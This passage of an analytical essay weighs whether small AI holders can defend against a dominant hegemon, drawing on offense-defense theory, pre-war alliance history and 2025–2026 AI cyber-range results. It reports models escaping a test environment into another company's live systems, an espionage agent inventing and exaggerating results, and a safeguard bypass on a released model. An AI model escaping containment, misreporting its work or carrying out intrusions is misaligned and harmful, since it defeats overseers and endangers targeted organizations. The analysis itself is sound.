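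Assuming that the two sides' discoveries are unrelated makes the defender's position look worse. If both sides use similar AI tools, they may find the same flaws, which Garfinkel and Dafoe conclude would favor defense. This overlap helps the defender much less against a hegemon. With ten flaws and 5 units of effort on each side, the attacker expects 2.5 zero-days if the searches are unrelated and none if both sides find flaws in the same order. But if the attacker spends 20 units against the defender's 5, it finds all ten flaws in either case and keeps five zero-days.

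A hegemon may have a better model as well as more computing time. *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now* (2026) treats effort as decisive. It argues that a defender must spend more than its attackers on finding exploits, and notes that models in British government tests were still making progress at the largest budget allowed. The programmer antirez replies that running the same model on the same code many times eventually stops turning up new bugs, and that the limit is then the model's intelligence. If he is right, a holder with an inferior model could stop finding new flaws after seven of ten, and the hegemon would still have the other three to exploit however long the holder kept searching. The first view suggests that more money would help a weak holder, and the second that access to a better model would.

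Finally, the efforts of the two sides may not grow together. Murphy and Stone stress that scaling arguments depend on defenders investing, while many firms treat security as a low priority because they don't expect an attack. In the ten-flaw example, if a holder stays at 1 unit while the hegemon goes from 4 to 10, the expected number of zero-days rises from 3.6 to 9. Beyond 10 units, the hegemon gains nothing, since it has already found every flaw. So the holder's failure to invest can do more harm than the hegemon's continued growth.

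### Does technology shift the balance for good?

*The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes* (Tabarrok 2023) finds little sign that earlier technologies pushed the balance first one way and then the other, as AI might. The cost of computing has fallen by seven orders of magnitude since the 1970s, yet cyberattacks have neither disappeared nor overwhelmed the internet. The share of people who die in war each year varied a great deal between 1400 and 2013 but had almost no long-run trend, even though armies went from swords to airstrikes. The cost of reading a human genome fell by six orders of magnitude without a noticeable increase in biological attacks. Tabarrok tentatively suggests that this is because attackers also have to defend themselves. An invader must hold what it has conquered and hackers need good security, so a technology that makes attack or defense easier may not change which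 side has the advantage.

Commenters on the essay objected that deaths in war depend on many things besides the offense-defense balance. One, Ben Stewart, cited cannon and machine guns as technologies that did shift the balance. Another, gwern, observed that a graph of past deaths cannot show the effect of weapons that states could build but have had no reason to use.

In *Thoughts on "The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes"*, O'Keefe argues that worldwide deaths do not measure the offense-defense balance, because the balance describes a pair of opponents and usually a particular territory. Easy conquest may cause more wars, but strong defenses can make wars longer and deadlier, as in the First World War. O'Keefe thinks territory may be a better guide. Four states now control about 30 percent of the world's land, while 100,000 years ago the four most powerful groups surely held far less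 than 1 percent. This would fit a long-run advantage for attack, although better roads and administration could also explain why states grew.

O'Keefe's more important point for dispersed holders is that an attacker may need only a temporary advantage. A conquered people gains nothing if its conqueror's weapons become obsolete a century later. O'Keefe writes about a conflict between humanity and a misaligned AI, but the point applies equally to a hegemon. If growth in AI favors attack before it favors defense, holders have to survive the first period to benefit from the second. Tabarrok's explanation is also weaker in this case, because a hegemon has little need to defend itself against holders too weak to strike back.

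There is also an economic argument for stability. When attacks get cheaper, defenders will pay for any countermeasure that costs less than the loss it prevents. Accurate long-range rifles made it much easier to shoot a president, and security services responded with armored cars and bulletproof glass. If $10,000 worth of drones can sink a $10 billion aircraft carrier, the navy has reason to spend almost any smaller sum on stopping them. Forecasts that project improvements in attack but assume defense stays the same therefore overstate the damage.

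But this argument is about damage, which can stay the same while r falls a long way if defenders spend more. A navy can usually find the money, whereas a small holder may already be spending all it has. If r falls from 60 to 15, a holder with 1 unit of resources can no longer withstand a hegemon with 30, and it needs more than 2 units to be safe. The extra resources may be well worth getting, but other holders may be the only source. A stable historical record could therefore include many cases in which the weak adapted by finding allies.

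## How have states chosen between self-defense and alliance?

Before each world war, Europe's great powers had to decide how much to rely on their own defenses and how much to commit to alliances. Before 1914, most of their leaders thought attack was easy, and they formed tight alliances. In the late 1930s, most thought defense was strong, and each tried to leave the fighting to someone else. The political scientists Christensen and Snyder (1990) built a theory of alliances on this contrast in *Chain Gangs and Passed Bucks*. The leaders acted roughly in line with the two-part argument about AI holders, but both times they were wrong about whether attack or defense had the advantage.

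### Why a state binds itself or holds back

Christensen and Snyder start from a gap in Kenneth Waltz's *Theory of International Politics* (1979), which explains how states balance against powerful rivals. Waltz argued that when there are several great powers, states are prone to two opposite mistakes. They may chain-gang, following a reckless ally into war because they could not survive its defeat, or they may pass the buck, letting an aggressor grow while each waits for another to stop it. Waltz did not say which mistake to expect, so his theory fits opposite policies and cannot help a state choose between them.

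Christensen and Snyder add what leaders believe about the offense-defense balance. If they believe attack is easy, the reasoning goes like this:

1. Several powers have similar strength, and each needs some of the others to keep an aggressor in check.
2. Because conquest looks quick, an ally under attack will fall unless help comes immediately.
3. Its fall would leave the remaining powers facing a stronger aggressor with fewer friends.
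4. Each power therefore promises its support in advance, whatever the quarrel is about, and plans to fight at full strength from the first day.

If leaders believe defense is easy, they see little risk in waiting while another state is attacked. They expect the victim to hold out, perhaps without any help. Even if the aggressor wins, they expect a long war to have worn it down, while the states that stayed out keep all their strength.

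### Two wars and two mistakes

Germany's war plan in 1914 was to defeat France quickly and then turn on Russia. Its author, Alfred von Schlieffen, knew that modern firepower helped soldiers in trenches, but he thought an army could go around them. He also greatly exaggerated France's ability to attack. Under the plan, any war in Eastern Europe would immediately become a war with France as well. The plan also left few German troops facing Russia at the start, so Germany needed to keep Austria as an ally.

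France gave Russia little support in a dispute over Bosnia in 1909. It changed its policy after Russia gave it equally little support in the 1911 Franco-German crisis over Morocco. French leaders now thought war with Germany was nearly inevitable, and they feared fighting it alone more than being drawn into a Balkan war. When Austria mobilized part of its army in November 1912, the French defense minister scolded a Russian officer for Russia's weak response.

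Russia's generals came to believe that Germany would attack France first, which gave them a good reason to wait. But they also came to fear that France might collapse at once and leave them to face Germany alone, so they tightened their alliance with the French. In August 1914 Russia invaded East Prussia before its army was ready. Germany moved two army corps from the west to meet the invasion and destroyed a Russian army of 100,000 men at Tannenberg.

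Britain, protected by the Channel and a strong fleet, made the smallest commitment, an initial force of about four divisions. It abandoned this caution only in 1916, when France was close to exhaustion. So the state with the best defenses also had the loosest ties to its allies, as the theory predicts.

By the 1930s the trench warfare of the First World War had persuaded most leaders that conquest was slow. In September 1938 Hitler threatened Czechoslovakia, which had 34 good divisions and strong border fortifications. Conquering it would have taken most of his army, leaving eight divisions in the west, where France would have had a seven-to-one advantage. Germany's western fortifications were 5 percent complete. France refused to fight, but it went to war over Poland a year later, when Germany had 35 divisions in the west and had increased its bunkers there from 517 to 11,283.

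Britain's position explains this reversal. French leaders believed that they would lose a long war alone but could win a defensive one with full British help. Britain offered none in 1938, but in 1939 it guaranteed Poland and began to enlarge its army. The French also had a diplomatic reason to leave the Belgian end of the Maginot Line open, since a complete wall might have tempted Britain to keep its army at home. Britain's war minister, Leslie Hore-Belisha, wanted Britain to announce that it would never send an army, arguing that France would then have to extend the wall at its own expense.

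Stalin expected France and Britain to hold out for a long time. One of his generals had come back from the Spanish Civil War convinced that massed tanks could not break through. France fell within weeks. According to his successor, Nikita Khrushchev, Stalin then asked, "Couldn't they put up any resistance at all?" Germany had beaten its neighbors a few at a time, and by 1941 it got 40 percent of its steel from outside its 1937 borders.

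Christensen and Snyder judge that perceptions of the offense-defense balance before the two world wars were "almost exactly wrong". Trenches, machine guns and railroads strongly favored defense in 1914, while conditions in the late 1930s were much better for the attacker. They suggest that leaders had learned too much from the last big war. Civilians also did little to supervise generals who liked offensive plans before 1914, and in the 1930s some civilians were looking for reasons not to send an army abroad.

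The false belief in attack helped turn a local quarrel into a war across Europe, and the false belief in defense let Germany defeat isolated opponents one at a time. AI holders could repeat the second mistake. A holder may need no allies if r exceeds the self-protection threshold, but it has to act on an estimate of r. Suppose, as in the earlier example, a hegemon has 30 units and 70 holders have one unit each. If r is really 3, any 11 holders could protect one another. But if they all believe that r is 40, none has a reason to join the others, and they may discover the error only when the hegemon defeats the first of them.

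In the 1930s, France's leaders did not think France could hold off Germany alone, but they thought France and Britain could do so together. Each government tried to contribute as little as possible to the joint effort. Their situation therefore resembles the wide middle range of r, where a holder needs help but defense is strong enough that each holder hopes others will provide it.

Trust in defense sometimes keeps the peace. Germany attacked nobody in the late 1880s because each of its opponents looked too strong to conquer. Christensen and Snyder point out that in the 1930s the states that wanted peace had more faith in defense than Germany did, so they were unwilling to attack it from behind to help the victims it was willing to attack. For AI holders, this means that a strong defense deters a hegemon only if the hegemon also believes the defense is strong.

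Better protection at home can even make a state more willing to help others. In 1938 the British prime minister, Neville Chamberlain, feared that German bombers would devastate British cities. Britain then spent more on fighter aircraft, and by mid-1939 he thought an air attack would probably fail. This made it easier for him to guarantee Poland's independence.

### Did beliefs about the balance really decide?

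Christensen and Snyder consider several other reasons why the powers cooperated less in the 1930s than before 1914. They argue that distrust between capitalist France and the communist Soviet Union cannot fully explain the difference, because republican France had allied with the Russian tsar. They argue that Poland's position between Germany and the Soviet Union cannot explain it either, because Stalin kept waiting after the two countries had divided Poland and shared a border.

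Another possibility is that France was weaker relative to Germany than in 1914. But a weak state gains from staying behind its defenses only if it thinks defense works. Otherwise, it has a reason to strike first. Horror at the casualties of the First World War doesn't explain Stalin's behavior. It doesn't fully explain France's either, since France could have abandoned Poland and hoped Hitler would go east. Finally, leaders may have concluded from 1914 that tight alliances cause wars. Christensen and Snyder found little evidence of this, but they admit they did not search thoroughly.

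A more serious problem is that leaders sometimes used the offense-defense balance as an excuse. In 1938 Maurice Gamelin, the French chief of staff, told French politicians that attacking Germany's western defenses would be slow and bloody, but he told Chamberlain that a joint attack would surely succeed. The British military writer B. H. Liddell Hart developed his ideas about why defense would hold only after he had decided that Britain should not send a large army to the continent.

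If leaders wanted to avoid a burden before they formed their beliefs about the offense-defense balance, those beliefs explain less than the theory claims. Christensen and Snyder accept part of this objection, but they think French leaders sincerely believed that France and Britain together could stop Germany. An AI holder today could deceive itself in the same way, because a firm that doesn't want to pay for a coalition has a strong incentive to accept an estimate that overstates its own security.

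### The price of having allies

A state that joins an alliance risks what Glenn Snyder (1984), in *The Security Dilemma in Alliance Politics*, calls abandonment and entrapment. It is abandoned if an ally fails to help when it should, and entrapped if an ally drags it into a war over interests it doesn't share. Buck-passing occurs when many allies abandon one another, and chain-ganging when they entrap one another.

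When a state reduces the risk of losing an ally, it tends to increase the risk of being drawn into that ally's wars, and vice versa. A firm promise makes an ally more loyal, but it may also make the ally more aggressive, since it can count on support. A vague promise gives the state more control over its ally, because it can credibly threaten to stay out, but it may encourage the enemy. Before 1914 the British foreign secretary, Edward Grey, could see that Britain's closer ties with France and Russia frightened Germany. Glenn Snyder argues that Grey could do little about it, because he feared losing both partners if he tried to reassure Germany.

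The ally that needs the other more has to give more. France won firmer support from Russia by increasing its own commitment, but it got a firmer commitment from Britain, which arguably depended more on France than France did on Britain. A small AI holder that joined a coalition with a large company would probably have to give more, as France did with Russia.

Allies can also agree on when a promise stops applying. Rubin (2026) argues that a state may justifiably break a defense commitment if it reasonably believes that its ally is very likely to entrap it soon and that raising its concerns won't lower the risk. Holders could write a similar exit into a coalition's rules. This would protect members from a reckless partner, but it would also give them another reason to fear being abandoned.

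### How much allies add

*Offense, Defense, and the Causes of War* (Van Evera 1998) treats alliances as part of the offense-defense balance, because conquest is harder if other states will fight the aggressor. Allies have to be left out of r, but Van Evera's history of Europe is still useful because it shows how the danger of attack could change when alliances changed.

Between 1856 and 1871, mass armies helped attackers, while deadlier rifles and railroads helped defenders. The bigger change was diplomatic. Britain withdrew from continental affairs and Russia lost interest in maintaining the balance of power farther west, so Prussia could fight one opponent at a time. It joined Austria against Denmark in 1864, then turned on Austria in 1866. Napoleon III of France stayed out of the 1866 war because he expected Austria and Prussia to exhaust each other, but Prussia won quickly and went on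 to defeat France in the war of 1870.

After that war, outsiders began to intervene again, and in 1875 Britain and Russia together warned Germany not to attack France a second time. From 1879 the German chancellor, Otto von Bismarck, built a network of defensive alliances that Van Evera credits with helping to keep the peace. In the 1880s each power may have looked too strong to conquer, but many also had allies, and Bismarck wanted no more conquests, so the decade is weak evidence that states can be safe alone.

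Van Evera also explains why holders might fail to combine even when they need to. Easy conquest gives states a reason to rush to a victim's aid, since the victim's fall would endanger them too, but help may arrive too late. Governments also keep more secrets when conquest is easy, because losing one could be fatal. They gain more by cheating as well, so they bargain harder and demand proof that is difficult to get. Van Evera thinks the combined dangers of easy conquest outweigh the extra cooperation. If he is right, a coalition becomes harder to build under the same conditions in which the second half of the argument requires one.

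Conquest is even more dangerous if the conqueror can use what it captures. Ted Hopf, in a 1991 article on Europe between 1495 and 1559, counts this as part of the offense-defense balance, along with military technology and leaders' strategic beliefs. The number of great powers changed during those years, but war remained about equally common, and Hopf's explanation is that the balance hardly changed. For AI holders, keeping r separate from the value of captured resources is clearer, because a hegemon may be able to break into a data center but not run the machines.

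### What the critics dispute

Jack Levy, a political scientist who reviewed attempts to measure the offense-defense balance, argued that it is so hard to measure that neither scholars nor leaders can judge it reliably. Christensen and Snyder largely avoid the problem by asking what leaders believed, which letters and war plans can show. This is a reasonable way to explain alliances, but it is less useful to a holder deciding whether it is safe, because its safety depends on the actual balance.

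Stephen Biddle, another critic, emphasizes how armies use their forces more than which weapons they have. The fall of France in 1940 supports this view, because both sides had tanks but Germany used them far better. A weak holder should therefore not expect to be secure just because it has bought the same AI model as a stronger holder.

There is also little evidence for the broader theory that easy conquest causes war. In *The Offense-Defense Balance and War Since 1648*, James Fearon criticizes scholars for drawing their hypotheses from the First World War and then using the same war as their main test. He also argued in a 1995 version of the paper that easy conquest should make states more cautious, because losing a war would be more likely to destroy them. Van Evera finds this logic sound but says very few policymakers have reasoned that way. In his own study of Europe since 1789, war follows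 the perceived balance closely and the actual balance only loosely. But he estimated both balances himself, and it is hard to judge how threatened leaders felt without being influenced by the wars that followed.

The alliance theory has a similar weakness, since Christensen and Snyder developed it to explain the two cases that support it. The changes in French and Russian policy after 1911 give it some further support, because they show alliances tightening as beliefs changed within a few years. But 1914 may not be a clear case of chain-ganging. Glenn Snyder notes that some historians think Germany wanted the war, and if so, its allies did not simply drag it in. Christensen and Snyder reply that even these historians accept that Germany did not want a world war.

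Later work has done more to extend the theory than to settle the dispute. Christensen returned to European alliances in a 1997 article covering 1865 to 1940. In *Buck-passing, Chain-ganging and Alliances in the Multipolar Indo-Asia-Pacific* (2020), Richey applies the theory to US allies in Asia and predicts that they are more likely to pass the buck than to chain-gang, because defense is stronger there. This is a forecast, so it can't yet count as a successful test of the theory.

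### From states to firms and people

The temptation to leave resistance to others probably carries over best from states to AI holders, since it requires only that one holder benefits when another resists the hegemon. Chain-ganging is less certain to carry over. Germany could not risk losing Austria, but one holder among 70 would seldom matter so much to the rest. Much depends on the size of the coalition. If r is 3 and the coalition has exactly the 11 members it needs, each one is indispensable and could drag the others into its quarrels. If it has 20, as many as nine could leave without exposing the rest, so each has more reason to hope that others will resist in its place.

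The role of geography in state alliances applies poorly to AI holders. France could have helped Czechoslovakia by attacking Germany from the other side, because Germany lay between them. Christensen and Snyder warn that even among states, this logic weakens when sea and air power matter more than armies on land. A family or a small firm usually can't attack a hegemon, so it would have to help a victim by sending computing time, warnings or skilled people.

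States have no authority above them to enforce their promises, but firms and individuals do. Companies can sign a contract to defend one another and sue a partner that doesn't deliver, which should reduce the fear of abandonment. This advantage disappears if the hegemon is the government that runs the courts, or is strong enough to ignore them.

Holders may also have much less time than states to arrange help. Glenn Snyder assumes that states cannot form an alliance after a war begins, which he thinks has been true only since about 1870, when wars became faster. In 1910 a French officer in Berlin still expected the decisive battles to take 20 or 30 days from mobilization. An attack on a holder's computers could be over in hours, so its allies would have to agree beforehand on what each would send.

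## Can each holder secure its own computers with AI?

To take over a holder's computers, a hegemon has to find a way in, write a program that uses it, move from the first machine to something valuable, and finish before anyone shuts it out. AI can speed up each step. It can also help the holder find its own flaws, watch for intruders and repair the damage. A holder's chances depend on how close its AI is to the hegemon's in capability and how quickly it can act on what the AI finds.

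### From finding a flaw to fixing it

Attackers and defenders both begin by searching software for flaws. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes two successes for defenders. In the AI Cyber Challenge, a two-year contest run by the US military research agency DARPA that ended in August 2025, competing systems found, exploited and patched flaws in real open-source projects without human help. In July 2025, Google's AI agent Big Sleep identified a critical flaw in SQLite, a widely used database program. Only attackers had known about the flaw, and it was fixed before they could use it.

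An attacker who finds a flaw then has to write an exploit, a program that uses the flaw. AI probably helps defenders less at this stage, since they need exploits mainly to check how serious a flaw is.

Next, the intruder moves through the network. Lohn (2025) points out in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* that an intruder usually has to get past several layers of defense, and that a misstep at any of them could end the attack. Suppose the intruder has a 60 percent chance of passing each of five independent layers. It passes all five about 8 percent of the time. If AI raises its chance at each layer to 90 percent, it passes all five about 59 percent of the time.

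A holder has an advantage inside its own network because it can run the largest model its computers can handle and give that model a full view of the network. An intruder has to run a small program on the holder's computers or send data to a larger model outside, and the holder may notice either one. So a hegemon with thirty times the holder's computing power cannot use most of it inside the holder's network. But before the attack, it can use all of that power to search for flaws in any software it can get a copy of.

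Small organizations usually cannot employ teams to watch for intruders day and night, as large ones do. Lohn expects reliable AI to help substantially by investigating alarms at any hour and reading data that people now discard because there is too much of it. But attackers can deceive AI systems. If a holder lets its AI shut down suspicious computers, an attacker can trick it into shutting down healthy ones.

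The holder must also install fixes without breaking anything. Organizations have good reason to test updates first, because a faulty one can do serious damage. In 2024 an update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed computers and grounded flights. AI could do much of this testing, but somebody still has to approve the change and restart the machines.

AI may also remove whole classes of flaws. Murphy and Stone note that researchers have proposed using it to rewrite old programs in languages that prevent common errors in handling memory. It could also help with formal verification, the mathematical proof that a program meets its specification. Lohn argues that even a superintelligent AI could not break a verified program directly and would have to attack an assumption behind the proof, such as that the hardware works correctly.

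Random passwords offer similar protection against a larger opponent. If each character can be any of 64 symbols, one more character makes a password 64 times as hard to guess, which more than cancels a thirtyfold lead in computing power. Against guessing, r can therefore be enormous, but a hegemon would try to steal the password instead.

There may also be much more software to protect. Woodward and Rogoyski warn that people with little coding expertise now use AI to write programs, and that companies are putting these programs into everyday use.

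### Nine arguments for each side

Scholars have debated for decades whether computer networks favor attackers or defenders. Lohn collected nine arguments for each side and considered how AI might affect them.

| Favors | Argument | What AI might change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Defense | Defenders design their own networks | Small organizations get expert help with the design |
| Defense | Backups and manual controls limit the damage | AI finds unacceptable risks, but people may forget how to work without it |
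| Defense | Defenders can observe their networks | AI reads more data, but attackers can deceive it |
| Defense | Defenders can install more computing power on site | They can run larger models there than intruders can |
| Defense | Attackers must get past every layer | Defenders can manage more layers, and attackers can try more often |
| Defense | Defenders outnumber attackers | Defenders share discoveries faster, but more people can attack |
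| Defense | Attacks take time | Slow stages of an attack become faster |
| Defense | Attackers risk retaliation | Attackers may trust reliable AI with riskier operations |
| Defense | Most attacks are illegitimate | Little changes directly |
| Offense | One success is enough | Attackers make more attempts |
| Offense | Attackers choose the victim | They can select targets more finely, but may find fewer weak ones |
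| Offense | Attackers choose the time | They react faster to new openings, though defenders may gain more from speed |
| Offense | Attackers choose the goal | AI agents can choose one after they get in |
| Offense | Targets are easy to find | Defenders may get better at finding attackers |
| Offense | Defenders must keep systems running | Better testing makes updates safer |
| Offense | Defenders have more bureaucracy | Slow approvals cost more when attacks speed up |
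| Offense | Defenders repeat the same mistakes | AI may copy one mistake into many programs, or vary its designs |
| Offense | Many systems rely on one component | Systems grow more complex, but AI may reveal the weak points |

Lohn calls these assessments preliminary and, like Garfinkel and Dafoe, doubts that a single balance could sum them up.

The case for defense looks weaker when a lone holder faces a hegemon. Many defenders help only if they share what they learn, which is already a form of cooperation. Retaliation and the law restrain criminals better than they would restrain a hegemon. The other six arguments for defense concern what a holder can do with its own systems and how long an attack takes. Among the arguments for offense, the attacker's choice of victim matters a great deal, because a hegemon can begin with the weakest holder. The argument about bureaucracy does not apply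 to small holders, such as a family or a ten-person firm, because they have little of it.

The number of attempts also matters. A defense that stops 99 percent of attempts still has a 63 percent chance of failing at least once in 100 attempts. If AI lets the hegemon make 1,000 attempts, the holder has to stop 99.9 percent of them to keep the risk the same. However, each failed attempt may reveal something about the hegemon's methods.

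As Woodward and Rogoyski summarize her argument, the cybersecurity scholar Rebecca Slayton thinks the balance between attack and defense in cyberspace depends on the cost of building and managing a capable organization, rather than simply favoring attack. Some organizations find that work much harder than others do. As with Biddle's armies, two holders with the same model and budget may therefore have very different values of r.

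### What AI attackers have achieved

In November 2025 the AI company Anthropic disclosed that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its coding agent for espionage against about 30 organizations in technology, finance, chemicals and government. The agent did an estimated 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work, and people stepped in at only a few points. Only a small number of the attempted break-ins succeeded. The agent also exaggerated its findings and invented some results, so the operators had to check its work.

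Woodward and Rogoyski note that the AI-run campaigns observed so far exploited familiar weaknesses, such as unpatched systems and default passwords. They conclude that AI does not yet get attackers into systems with sound basic security. But a July 2026 incident they describe makes that conclusion less reassuring. OpenAI was testing several of its most capable models, with reduced safeguards, in an environment it believed was isolated. The models obtained login credentials, found a previously unknown flaw and reached the live systems of another AI company, Hugging Face.

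Researchers compare models in controlled tests on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where a model tries to carry out a whole attack. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) built one called The Last Ones, which represents a weakly defended company with about 20 computers. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. AISI reported in April 2026 that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it.

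In July AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model completed the range in one of ten attempts and reached step 17 on average. The best closed models, which users can access only through their developers, completed it in six or seven of ten attempts. The most capable American models reached step 28.5 on average.

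If Kimi K3's true success rate is one in ten, an attacker making ten attempts would have about a 65 percent chance of succeeding at least once. Ten attempts are too few to estimate that rate well, but a less reliable model can still be dangerous if its user can keep trying. Kimi K3 was much weaker at writing exploits. On a benchmark of 41 recent flaws in the software that runs web programs in Chrome, it never managed to run code of its choice on the target. The best closed models did so for 20 of the 41 on average.

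These results come from tests that favored the attacker. UK AISI and CAISI gave the models initial access to the range, which has a deliberately built route through it, no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. They also switched off the closed models' safeguards. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks.

A harder test followed in December. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a range that simulates a company doing sensitive commercial research, with stronger security and no planted route. AISI took five months to design, build and secure it, and had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 attempts. GPT-6 Astra solved it in every run it completed, while the older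 GPT-5.6 Sol always failed.

Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that a typical successful run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168. For GPT-6 Astra, the median was 42.6 hours and $429. If the company had spent only $10,000 on security, an attack costing $168 would put r below 0.02, far under the threshold of 30 in the earlier example. This figure is crude because it leaves out the cost of training the model, and a different network would give a different result.

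The test conditions also gave the models some help. According to Help Net Security, the test's limits included disabled safeguards, an important Windows protection that was switched off, and a configuration mistake that gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. The range had automatic protection on its computers but no security team. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said the results do not prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organization, or that it could evade a capable security team. AISI, however, called its findings "a floor, not a ceiling", as quoted in The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026).

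A company with GPT-6.2 Astra could have spent the same $168 looking for routes into its own network, then closed them. But if it had tested its defenses only with GPT-5.6 Sol, it would have seen every attack fail and might have thought it was safe. This fits antirez's point that the model's intelligence, not the amount of searching, eventually sets the limit.

### Organizations that patch slowly

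Many holders could not close such routes in time. Murphy and Stone distinguish leading-edge organizations, which can quickly improve their defenses, from trailing-edge ones, which run old software and have too few security staff. They place most firms in the second group. Besides the low British patching rate mentioned earlier, they cite findings that only 40 percent of UK businesses had adopted two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity in addition to a password. They also report that only 19 percent had given staff any cybersecurity training in the previous year.

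This neglect may once have made financial sense because, as Murphy and Stone argue, there have been more vulnerable firms than skilled attackers. Suppose an attack on a small firm has a one-in-ten chance of earning $5,000. The expected return is $500, so nobody would pay an expert $3,000 to carry it out. If an AI system can do it for $168, the attack becomes profitable.

A hegemon does not need its attacks to be profitable. It could attack all 70 holders in the earlier example at once for less than $12,000, at $168 each.

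After the December test, the NCSC advised organizations to deal with flaws "within hours, not days" and to take offline any old systems that they cannot scan, patch or monitor. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that the NCSC acknowledged none of this advice is new. A firm that now takes two weeks to install an update would have to work 42 times as fast to fix flaws within eight hours. A better AI model will help with part of that work, but it cannot replace a machine whose manufacturer no longer issues updates.

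Organizations that use AI extensively for security seem to lose less from break-ins. Woodward and Rogoyski cite an IBM study that found they saved more than $2 million per incident on average. But these organizations were probably already better run, so AI may not explain all of the savings. Large public bodies are also vulnerable. Engadget reports that an AI-powered hack disabled some of the online services of Britain's Department for Work and Pensions for days.

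### How long a lagging holder stays exposed

A holder can get its own capable model by downloading one with open weights. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared two leading Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with closed models. On 70 short cyber tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months earlier. On The Last Ones, it got as far as a closed model released almost seven months earlier. AISI therefore put the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for most of 2025.

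AISI sees the lag as time for defenders to fix their systems with the best closed models before criminals get similar capabilities without safeguards. But when the hegemon has the best model, the lag puts the holder at a disadvantage.

Suppose that on January 1 a hegemon gets a model that can find flaws in a holder's systems that no earlier model could find. The holder relies on open-weight models and gets a comparable one on June 1. It finds the flaws immediately but needs two weeks to install the fixes, so the hegemon has had about five and a half months to attack. In general, the exposure lasts about as long as the lag and the patching delay combined:

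| Holder | Lag | Patching delay | Exposure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Has the hegemon's model and patches within a day | none | 1 day | 1 day |
| Has the hegemon's model and patches slowly | none | 3 months | 3 months |
| Uses open weights and patches in two weeks | 4 to 7 months | 2 weeks | about 4.5 to 7.5 months |
| Uses open weights and patches slowly | 4 to 7 months | 3 months | 7 to 10 months |

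Faster patching barely shortens the third holder's exposure, because nearly all of it comes from the lag. The exposure may be much shorter if the software's maker finds the flaw first with a frontier model and issues a fix. It may be longer if a hegemon uses a model privately before its public release, since AISI counts from public release dates. Each major improvement in the hegemon's models starts a new period of exposure. If these improvements came every five months, the holder in the example would never be completely safe.

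The lag between closed and open-weight models is uncertain. AISI warns that its estimate does not predict whether open-weight models will match the large jump that two closed models made in April 2026. Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones only about three months after AISI reported the first success by a closed model, but its poor results on exploits suggest that it had not fully caught up. These tests measure skill at attack, and open-weight models could lag by more or less at defensive tasks such as writing patches or spotting intruders.

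Many holders would also struggle to run the best open-weight models. TechInformed reports that Moonshot released Kimi K3's weights after the assessment, so anyone with suitable hardware can now use it. But its 2.8 trillion parameters would take up 2.8 terabytes of memory at one byte each, far more than an ordinary office computer has.

### When the holder rents its AI

Renting a closed model can remove most of the lag, but the holder then depends on the provider and the provider's government. In June 2026, many users quickly lost access.

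On June 9, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went to a small group of partners for defensive security work. At 5:21 p.m. on June 12, Anthropic received an order from the US Commerce Department. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the order required Anthropic to get a license before providing either model to any foreign person, including its own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality right away, so it suspended both models for everyone.

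The order followed a report that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic objected in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that other public models could find the same flaws. On June 26 the government let selected US organizations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day, after a 19-day interruption.

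This was a fairly mild test of rented defense, because Anthropic's older, weaker models stayed available to its customers throughout. But a holder that had planned its security around Fable 5 had no time to prepare. A hegemon that controlled the provider could cut off a holder's AI just before attacking it. The order in which access returned also matters, because the government chose who got Mythos 5 back first and began with American organizations.

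The law offered little immediate protection. Mayer Brown notes that the Commerce Department had held in advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to cloud software was not an export. A customer with employees in Canada went to court to overturn the order. Even if such a case succeeds, a judgment may come long after a cyberattack is over.

A renter may also get less from a model than its owner. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the restored model has a new filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases but also flags harmless programming requests more often. CyberScoop concludes that Fable 5 will probably be even harder to use for defensive security. A hegemon with its own model could turn such filters off.

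Open weights solve part of this problem because no government can switch off a copy that a holder already has. But Woodward and Rogoyski point out that China could restrict its companies' future models. Holders would then keep their old copies but fall further behind with each new closed model.

### Which holders could resist alone

A few states and large technology companies could probably withstand a hegemon's cyberattack without help. They would need their own frontier models or ones almost as good, enough hardware to run them, and staff who can close a flaw within hours. They would still suffer some break-ins. Murphy and Stone count Microsoft among the leading-edge firms, yet attackers affiliated with the Chinese government hacked it in 2023. But these holders can find and remove intruders and rebuild their systems, so the hegemon might steal their data without gaining lasting control.

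Some small holders might also survive if they have little to defend. Lohn suggests that if expert AI becomes widely available, small organizations could become harder targets than large ones because attackers would have fewer ways in. A community could use a few well-tested programs, keep its most important machines off the internet, and maintain offline backups and manual controls. It might lose some services for days but could restore them. It could do this without matching the hegemon's model, though it would need someone able to set everything up.

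Most hospitals, towns, utilities and ordinary firms could not do the same today. They depend on many connected systems, some of them old, and a good model would mainly give them a longer list of flaws they cannot fix in time. A holder also could not rely on AI rented from the hegemon or a company the hegemon controls, no matter how quickly the holder patches its systems.

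## Can each holder protect its own information and judgment?

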